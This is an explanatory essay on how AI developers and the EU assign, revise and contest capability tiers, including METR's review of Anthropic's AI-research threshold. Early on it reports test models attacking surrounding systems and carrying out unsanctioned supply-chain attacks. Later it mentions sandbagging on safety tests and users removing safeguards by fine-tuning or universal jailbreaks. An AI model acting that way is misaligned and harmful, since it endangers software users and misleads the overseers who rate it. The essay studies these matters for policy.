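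OpenAI used decoy targets to test whether a model stuck on a hard task would attack the systems around it. Sol tried in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. But AISI reported on September 28 that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. By then OpenAI had revised its system card to say that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. AISI's finding affects how much protection a model in that tier needs, but not the tier itself, which measures ability.

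### The case for acting on doubt

OpenAI used a rule-out standard, so it tightened security when it could not rule out that the model was Critical, 25 days before it confirmed that it was. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent most of August developing a Critical model under controls meant for a High one. If someone had stolen the model in that time, OpenAI could not have recalled the copy.

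Anthropic's laboratory trial showed that the wait could be much longer in biology. A developer that insisted on a positive finding might release several generations of models before it had one. Users also keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so a score just below the threshold at release may understate what the same model can do six months later.

US regulators cannot always reason this way. A temporary drug order requires evidence of an imminent hazard, and the D.C. Circuit told fisheries officials to determine what was likely to happen to right whales rather than presume the worst. It is reasonable to require more evidence from these agencies because they restrict other people's liberty or livelihood, while a developer that acts on doubt mostly restricts itself and its customers.

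But moving a model to a higher tier as a precaution is a poor way to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would move other companies and governments to act too, but it found that its own uncertainty made for a weak public case. Being unable to show that a model is safe may be reason enough for one company to spend money on classifiers, but it is less likely to convince a legislature.

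### Who decides what counts as doubt?

A rule-out standard also lets the developer decide when it has ruled something out. Terms such as "meaningful" help, "hardened" systems and "many" have no agreed measure, so two honest reviewers could rate the same model differently, and a company with a product to sell could favor the reading that suits it. That could be a high rating as well as a low one, since a high rating makes the model look powerful.

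Developers still have a lot of discretion in these decisions. When OpenAI decided not to place Astra in the Critical tier for biology, for example, it used four tests, three of them new, in which the model predicted the results of biological experiments.

| What Astra had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells would package properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
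| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a bacterial virus and its host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical. It admitted that setting thresholds for the three new tests was difficult, and it based its preliminary figures partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. None of the experiments involved making a weapon, so the scores are indirect evidence of the ability to make one. A Critical rating in biology would also have triggered the stop rule, so OpenAI had more to lose from that rating than from any other.

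The scores give little sign that OpenAI skewed the result. Astra missed all four thresholds, three of them by a wide margin, and did about as well as Sol on two of the tests. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the thresholds and decided how close a miss had to be to leave the result in doubt. A company that wanted a different result could have changed any of these, and outsiders would have struggled to prove the choice wrong.

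Critics had seen a similar gap in the safeguards. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the 2025 version's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he objected that its sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra release partly supports this criticism. OpenAI published many measurements of its safeguards, but the framework doesn't specify what share of tricks a Critical model must resist, so OpenAI's leadership decided that 91.5 percent was enough.

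### Why Anthropic redesigned its policy

Anthropic responded to unclear thresholds by relying on them less. Anthropic says Level 3 was a success. The requirement pushed the company to develop better classifiers, which it could afford without outside help.

Anthropic had left the higher levels, Level 4 and above, largely undefined, hoping to define them as the risks became clearer. By 2026 it thought one company might be unable to provide some of the protections it had in mind. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also expected governments to act as models grew more dangerous, but they had moved slowly.

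Anthropic said that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would have defeated their purpose. Version 3.0 of its policy, published on February 24, 2026, instead separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons remain a firm commitment. Stronger measures, including security against theft by states, are now recommendations to the industry.

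AI developers now rely heavily on written arguments. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation use a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, have some of the same features. Each must explain how a model's abilities, the ways it might cause harm and the protections in place fit together, and then assess the overall risk. Under a fixed threshold, developers treat every model above it alike. A written argument lets them account for particular safeguards or weaknesses, and lets readers see which step is doubtful.

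However, such a report does not have to conclude that the risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 recommends that developers at certain thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become much more likely, but Anthropic does not promise to do so independently of what its rivals do. It also dropped an earlier promise to make such an argument at one of its AI-research thresholds. Williams and Freund note that the company could report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and go ahead with its model anyway. The new policy mainly requires the company to explain itself, rather than attaching a consequence to each level as the old one did.

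Version 3.0 also leaves out cyber operations, which the previous policy had listed as an ability under active assessment. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think a cyber catastrophe unlikely. Six months later OpenAI gave its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, so a model like Astra could be in OpenAI's top tier while Anthropic's policy has no corresponding threshold.

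Williams and Freund disliked the redesign at first and then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and an escape clause had always allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it will not honor, and they value that Risk Reports can cover models used only inside the company. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that people who believed the old promise have lost trust, and that other developers will copy the looser commitments without the extra reporting.

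They also object that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The company sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to black out in the published reports. The policy requires an outside reviewer only if Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the report and the model is "highly capable", which roughly means that it could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security. When the policy came out, Anthropic said none of its models yet required an outside review, though it had begun trial reviews.

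## On what grounds can an AI model's tier be lowered?

OpenAI and Anthropic have written procedures for moving a model to a higher tier but not for moving it back down. OpenAI's board has a general power to reverse decisions under the Preparedness Framework, which could include a model's rating, but OpenAI sets no criteria for doing so. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has no rule for withdrawing a finding that a model has crossed a threshold.

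Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the announcement explaining why Claude Opus 4 would launch with Level 3 safeguards, describes the clearest route to a lower tier. Anthropic said it would keep testing the model's weapons-related abilities, and if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, it "may remove or adjust" the protections.

Anthropic's 2026 policy, by contrast, commits the company to keeping "equally or more robust" measures in place over time for models past its basic threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although the details may change. The two texts are compatible if this commitment covers only models that have the ability, because it would then not apply to a model that turned out to lack it. Anthropic has not spelled this out, and a reader could also take the commitment as a promise never to weaken Level 3 measures for any model that has them.

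In their regular reviews, the companies look mainly for increases in risk. Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update the risk report on its most capable models, but it sees no need to if a model is "similarly safe or safer", so a decrease in risk can go unrecorded. The Fish and Wildlife Service, by contrast, must consider in its five-year reviews whether a species should move in either direction.

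One likely reason for the gap is that models don't stay at the frontier for long. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and by December 1 AISI had published tests of its successor. A developer that wants a less restricted product can build and rate a new model instead of reopening an old decision. But old models can stay in use for years, and their safeguards still cost money and obstruct legitimate work.

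A developer might argue for a lower tier because the first rating was wrong, the model has changed, the safeguards are better, or the world is less vulnerable. These arguments differ greatly in strength because a capability tier measures what a model can do, not how much harm it is likely to cause.

### The first rating was wrong

If a model never had the dangerous ability, it should leave the tier at once, as a miscounted species may on the Red List.

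Mistakes of this kind are likely when developers use a rule-out standard, because they can place a model in a tier before anyone has shown that it belongs there. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) anticipated "a substantial period" in which a model might not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule it out.

The same policy listed what Anthropic had to do to show that a model was below a threshold in the first place, and a company reversing a rating would presumably have to do much the same:

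- identify the most likely ways people could cause harm with the model, and make a compelling case that it had missed no important ones;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and explain the results;
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from a version without safety training;
- forecast whether further training or better methods would change the result before the next round of tests.

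Discrediting a single test would not be enough to lower a model's tier. Astra's Critical rating, for example, did not depend only on the benchmark whose flaws may have appeared in the model's training data. A low score on a new test would not be enough either, because OpenAI treats test results as minimum estimates. The company is also studying "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. Where it cannot overcome sandbagging, it suggests using a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

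### Why the same weights can become more dangerous

A drug has the same pharmacology ten years after it is scheduled. A model's weights also stay the same unless someone retrains it, but its abilities depend on the software connected to it and the people using it. A programmer can connect the model to a debugger or a web browser, write better instructions, or run many copies on one problem and keep the best answer. A user with the right access can also fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of examples.

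Anthropic allowed for this in its 2025 testing schedule. The company had to consider a full reassessment when a model became four times as capable as the last one tested, on a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. It also had to consider one after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities, even for an existing model. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure how much those improvements added.

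Until October 2024, the interval between tests was three months. Anthropic lengthened it because frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Under the 2026 policy, the company's regular Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, including old ones.

Improvements in tools weaken any argument for a downgrade that relies on old test results. A company that wants to show its first rating was too high has to test the model with the tools available now, which will usually be better than those used for the original rating.

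### The model has changed

A developer can retrain a model without dangerous material, try to erase particular knowledge from it, or produce a smaller version. If the new version lacks the ability that defines the tier, it belongs in a lower one. The original stays in its tier because anyone who still has its weights has the same dangerous model.

If OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High threshold, its framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the resulting version. (Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.) The framework has no matching rule for a cut-down version of a High or Critical model, so that version would need its own assessment to be placed in a lower tier than the original.

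In 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from a model's training to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, but it was still far better at hacking than the previous Kimi model, which had scored 33 percent.

The 9.5-point fall is a real change in the model, but it is weak grounds for a lower tier. Much of the skill needed to break into software is probably ordinary coding ability, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. A test score also doesn't translate directly into a tier. If a threshold concerned attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, testers would have to check whether the filtered model could still carry them out, and a score of 81 percent gives little reason to assume it couldn't.

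OpenAI lists both filtering training data and training a model to refuse as safeguards. Refusal training should not change a model's rating, because testers use a version that rarely refuses. Filtering can lower the rating, because the tested version also lacks the knowledge that filtering kept the model from learning.

Whether filtering should count toward a lower tier depends on who could reverse it. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can try to teach it the missing material, while a customer who reaches it only through a company's website cannot retrain it. OpenAI accordingly tells its testers to consider fine-tuning a model if the company plans to release the weights. A filtered model that regains its skills after such training should stay in its original tier.

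### After the weights are public

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If later tests showed that the model was more dangerous than previously thought, Moonshot could restrict its own service and take down its copy of the files, but it could not add a monitor to copies on other people's computers or switch them off.

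Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, an upgrade depends heavily on control of the weights, because none of the policy's remedies works on a copy that someone else holds. If a model needed Level 3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could block some of its answers, make monitoring more sensitive, or send requests on certain subjects to a weaker model. If those steps were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security against theft, delete the weights.

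Safeguards trained into the model are not a reliable substitute, because users can often remove them by fine-tuning. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might find its tests of resistance to misuse "difficult or impossible" to pass if the company released the model's weights. A government could still ban people from possessing or using the weights, as governments do with drugs, but it would have to find the people who had them.

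A mistaken downgrade does much more damage if it leads a company to release the model's weights than if the company only relaxes a filter on its own service, because it can restore the filter the same day.

### The safeguards are better

Better safeguards can justify releasing a model, but using them to lower its tier would be circular. The lower tier would not require those safeguards, and if the developer then removed them, the model would be as dangerous as before.

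OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, rated each model's risk both before and after safeguards were applied. The 2025 version abandoned what it called the "flawed approach" of rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, and had each safeguard assessed separately instead. The old method could mislead because a model that refuses every test question gets a low score, which doesn't show what would happen if an attacker got around the refusals.

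Anthropic now sells one model under two names, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A tier that measures ability has to be the same for both, since anyone who stole the weights would get the same model, without any safeguard that runs as a separate program.

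The arrangement resembles the division of marijuana between two schedules according to who supervises its supply. But the Justice Department had to change marijuana's schedule to change the controls, while an AI developer can vary the controls by user within the same tier. Anthropic's Level 3 protections include exemptions for trusted users, so the company can give a vetted laboratory more freedom without finding that the model has become less dangerous.

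OpenAI did much the same when it released Astra as a Critical model. It expects to adjust the extra checks so they interrupt legitimate work less often, and to widen access for people who defend computer networks. Both changes would loosen controls on a model that remains in the top tier.

A developer can also ease controls on research without lowering the model's tier. After the pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed each research job and let it resume if it met new security requirements, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By August 18, some of Astra's training and testing had restarted under the strictest controls, although OpenAI still suspected that the model was Critical.

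### The world is less vulnerable

Stronger defenses could justify lowering a model's tier in cybersecurity, because OpenAI defines those thresholds by the targets a model can defeat. If software makers use models like Astra to find and repair flaws in their browsers and operating systems, a hardened browser might withstand the original Astra after a few years. Astra would then no longer meet the definition of Critical, even though its weights had not changed.

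However, the developer would have to test this against current targets and with current tools. Many organizations install updates late or run equipment that no longer receives them, so a flaw can remain useful to attackers long after the software maker fixes it. Better tools for attackers could also offset better defenses.

In biology, stronger defenses are a better reason to change the controls on a model than to lower its tier. Faster vaccine production could limit the damage from a biological weapon, and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA could make one harder to build. But OpenAI's High threshold is based on how much a model helps a novice create a known threat, which a vaccine does not change.

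A company could also argue that its model adds little danger once rivals offer equally capable ones. The companies have largely ruled out this argument for ratings by using baselines from past years. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline in which the best AI models available are those of 2023.

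Comparing each model with whatever other models are available at the time would produce absurd results. If two companies released equally dangerous models, each could point out that its model gave an attacker nothing the other did not. Both models would then drop to a lower tier, even though an attacker could use either to build a weapon.

The argument is stronger when applied to controls. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, strict limits on a company's own model may burden honest users and stop few attackers. But the developer would have to show that the downloadable model is as capable at the dangerous task, and similar scores on general benchmarks would not be enough. The existence of one unsafe model is also a poor reason to give attackers a second that may be cheaper or easier to use.

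### Moving the line

A developer can also loosen controls by redefining the tiers, without any finding about a particular model. The companies have done this several times and gave reasons each time.

| Date | Change | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating an early level of autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards | That level of ability would not require Level 3 |
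| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its tracked categories | The risks do not meet its definition of severe harm |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category | It cannot fully study them without classified information |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its Level 3 security standard | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by users is the larger danger |
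| July 2026 | Anthropic specifies that steady progress does not meet its AI-research threshold | The threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration |

Revisions can also tighten a framework. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, and OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own tracked category in 2025.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the 2025 revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions across society. It continued to prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning and to investigate influence operations. This is a reasonable way to handle a danger that is hard to test for before release. But a manipulated election might not cause enough deaths, injuries or economic damage to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the definition largely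 determined how OpenAI treated persuasion.

OpenAI has since included a version of the same danger in a different document, its 2026 governance framework, which lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a systemic risk. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has set no tiers for it. Persuasive ability therefore has no tier in either document, although OpenAI accepts that it can be dangerous.

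A change to Anthropic's security standard took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company released Opus 4 under that standard. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it covered. The new version also excluded any sophisticated insider, defined as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the model's weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that widespread misuse was more likely to come from a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on many requests, than from theft by an employee.

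The timing suggests that Anthropic may have lowered the standard in order to meet it, though it doesn't prove that. The argument about jailbreaks is plausible for weapons that many people could make with a model's help. It is less reassuring if an employee sells the weights to someone who publishes them, because anyone could then use the model without safeguards.

The July 2026 revision concerns how fast AI research is going. Anthropic treats its threshold as crossed if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate. In its example, models normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and a factor of 3 from better algorithms each year, or 9 in total. Double the rate means two years' progress in one:

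9 × 9 = 81

The revision addressed a harder case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, so overall progress stays steady. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. That reasoning is sound if the threshold serves only as a warning of acceleration. But the threshold also determines which models are "highly capable", and therefore when heavily redacted Risk Reports must go to an outside reviewer. Under the revised wording, a company could depend on AI for much of its research without meeting the threshold.

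Critics object to companies' freedom to make such changes as much as to any particular change. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published as Anthropic was about to release Opus 4, pointed out that the companies' plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman worried about where OpenAI had set its thresholds, especially in cybersecurity, the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. Raising the cybersecurity threshold would therefore delay safeguards against both misuse and misalignment.

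The developers can reply that early thresholds were guesses, and that keeping a bad one wastes effort on the wrong danger. They also publish logs of their changes, so outsiders can see when a threshold has changed. But a reader who sees only a model's current tier may not realize that last year's definition would have put it in a higher one.

### When rivals take more risks

OpenAI may relax its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It argues that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may then adjust its requirements only if:

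- doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

This clause changes the controls but not the model's tier, which is the right way to respond to a rival's release. Its weakness is that OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's also sets a low minimum if the rival has almost none, so protection then depends mostly on the limit on overall risk.

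Anthropic's commitments about competitors mostly require it to be more careful when competitors are behind or have strong safety arguments. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.

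Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. A company is under the most pressure to cut corners in that situation, and Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If it relies heavily on rivals' behavior to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. The report must also acknowledge any significant absolute risk from Anthropic's models, even when they add little to the danger that rivals already create.

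Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's firm commitment to Level 3 applies whatever its competitors do. A competitor's carelessness is therefore not a reason to drop those protections, though it may be a reason not to add stronger ones.

### The European Union's written procedure

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets a company contest a model's tier before an outside authority, the European Commission. The Act has one upper tier for general-purpose models, called models "with systemic risk". Providers of these models must test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

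Under Article 51, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. With that notification, the provider may argue that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the tier.

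The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A designated model has a later route out:

1. The provider waits at least six months after the designation.
2. It submits a request with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision.
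3. The Commission must take the request into account, but it may choose whether to reassess the model.
4. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

A provider can meet the requirement for new reasons if it has changed its model or can show that circumstances have changed. Because the criteria include the number of users, a model could even lose its designation by becoming less popular, without any change in its abilities. The requirement is harder to meet when the original rating was mistaken. A provider could offer fresh test results as a new reason, but an error that was visible in the original evidence would not qualify, because it did not arise after the decision. The provider would have to challenge such an error in the EU's courts, usually within about two months. On the Red List, by contrast, assessors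 can correct a mistake sooner than they can recognize a recovery.

As the Act is worded, providers can request reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated. A provider whose model entered the tier through the presumption makes its case at notification, and the model's total training computation can never fall afterwards. The Commission can, however, change the computing threshold as technology improves. Raising it could remove many models from the presumption at once, without anyone testing whether they had become less dangerous.

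## Who may ask for a change of AI tier, and who must prove the case?

Under the EU AI Act, a company can ask the European Commission to lower its own model's tier. Outsiders who think a rating is wrong can object in several ways, but few of these require a reply, and none lets them demand a new rating.

### The channels open to outsiders

Anthropic provides for outside review of its Risk Reports. It picks the reviewer, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish freely, including criticism of the company's conduct. Anthropic doesn't promise to answer them. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and reviewers may see the report only after those two have approved it. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to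 call for a review that the policy would not otherwise require. The trust may be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Under Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the Act's upper tier. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model or place it in that tier, but it does not have to.

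American state laws deal with incidents and breaches of the law more than with ratings. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and lets the public report them too. It also protects employees who assess serious risks if they warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each user a monthly update. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours but has no comparable section on whistleblowers. A rating that is too low does not in itself count as an incident under either law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a materially false statement about following its own framework, but only the attorney general can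 bring the case.

Government institutes can test a model and publish the results, as the UK's AISI did with Astra. A government can also restrict a model without rating it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department cited undefined national security concerns in 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models.

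| Channel | Who may use it | What they may raise | Reply they are owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external review | Reviewers the company picks | Anything in the Risk Report, including a rating | None |
| EU alert | The scientific panel | A Union-level risk, or a model that belongs in the upper tier | None; the Commission may investigate |
| California incident report | Developers and the public | A critical safety incident | None |
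| California internal channel | Employees who assess serious risks | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | Monthly updates from the developer |
| New York incident report | Developers | A safety incident | None |
| Published government test | Government institutes | What a model can do | None |

### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

Outsiders have examined one rating in unusual detail. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. One way to meet it is with models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way concerns the pace of progress, and it has several conditions:

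- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
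- The trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The dispute began with Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR criticized the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

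In its next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic still considered the threshold unmet, but SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The report also covered an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than the company's best released model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, so people who judged the company's progress by its launches would have missed it.

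Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR read both versions and published its criticism on November 5 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*,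 adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. METR's main complaint was therefore that the public report understated the acceleration, not that the rating was wrong.

### How fast was Anthropic's research going?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a second study published the same day, covers a longer period. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. Most of its members concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between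 March 2024 and October 2025.

The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and the answer depends heavily on how the analyst uses it.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how to analyze the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

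METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

The cause was even harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

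In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That can be consistent with a mere doubling of overall progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithms each contribute a factor of 3, so doubled progress means a factor of 81. If computing power still contributes 3, algorithms must supply the rest:

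81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

Algorithms would have to improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in three. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons similarly and allows for a two- to threefold increase. If researchers' labor and the computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labor increases, labor must grow by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. This matches the staff's figure, which is suggestive, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

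Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Readers could not check that, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with the continued acceleration. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing a method for faster research could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But a company that only wanted to protect trade secrets would give the same reason, and the public can't tell which motive mattered more. In *AI R&D Is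 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

### The determination of November 10

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its position changed from one filing to the next.

| Date | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
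| November 9 | It did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" |

As Zinner notes, the last two statements are compatible, because the first is a rating of Mythos 5.2 alone and the second is about the direction of the company's research as a whole.

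The determination came five days after METR's publications, but there is no public evidence that they caused it. Anthropic had already warned on November 2 that it might soon meet the threshold. METR may still have had an influence, since Anthropic had a right to redact METR's text and so had probably seen a draft by then.

Acting on a forecast makes sense for this threshold because the research behind faster progress is finished by the time benchmarks show it. A company that waits for proof will always decide late. But outsiders cannot dispute a forecast they have not seen. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss.

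It is also unclear what the determination requires. Anthropic must commission an outside review if it concludes that a model crosses the threshold, but it has concluded that it expects this to happen without naming a model. Its plans for the threshold separately include Risk Reports with outside review, comprehensive logging of its AI development, and ambitious security research. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

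### Who should carry the burden?

The evidence about the July models was so close that the burden of proof could have decided the rating. Anthropic could not have proved that it was below the threshold, because it had privately admitted that it might be above, and METR could not have proved that Anthropic was above, because METR's own researchers leaned the other way.

People who want the developer to carry the burden of proof argue that it creates the risk and holds the evidence. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to present a case that their activities keep risks below acceptable limits. Anthropic moved partly in this direction in October 2024, when it replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new dangers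 or raise alarms too early.

A safety case has to state how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood or severity of harm directly. A risk threshold might, for example, bar a model from raising the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but much harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

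In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox, Krook and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the difficulty by working through an argument that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence in the conclusion, although the attempt helped them improve the argument.

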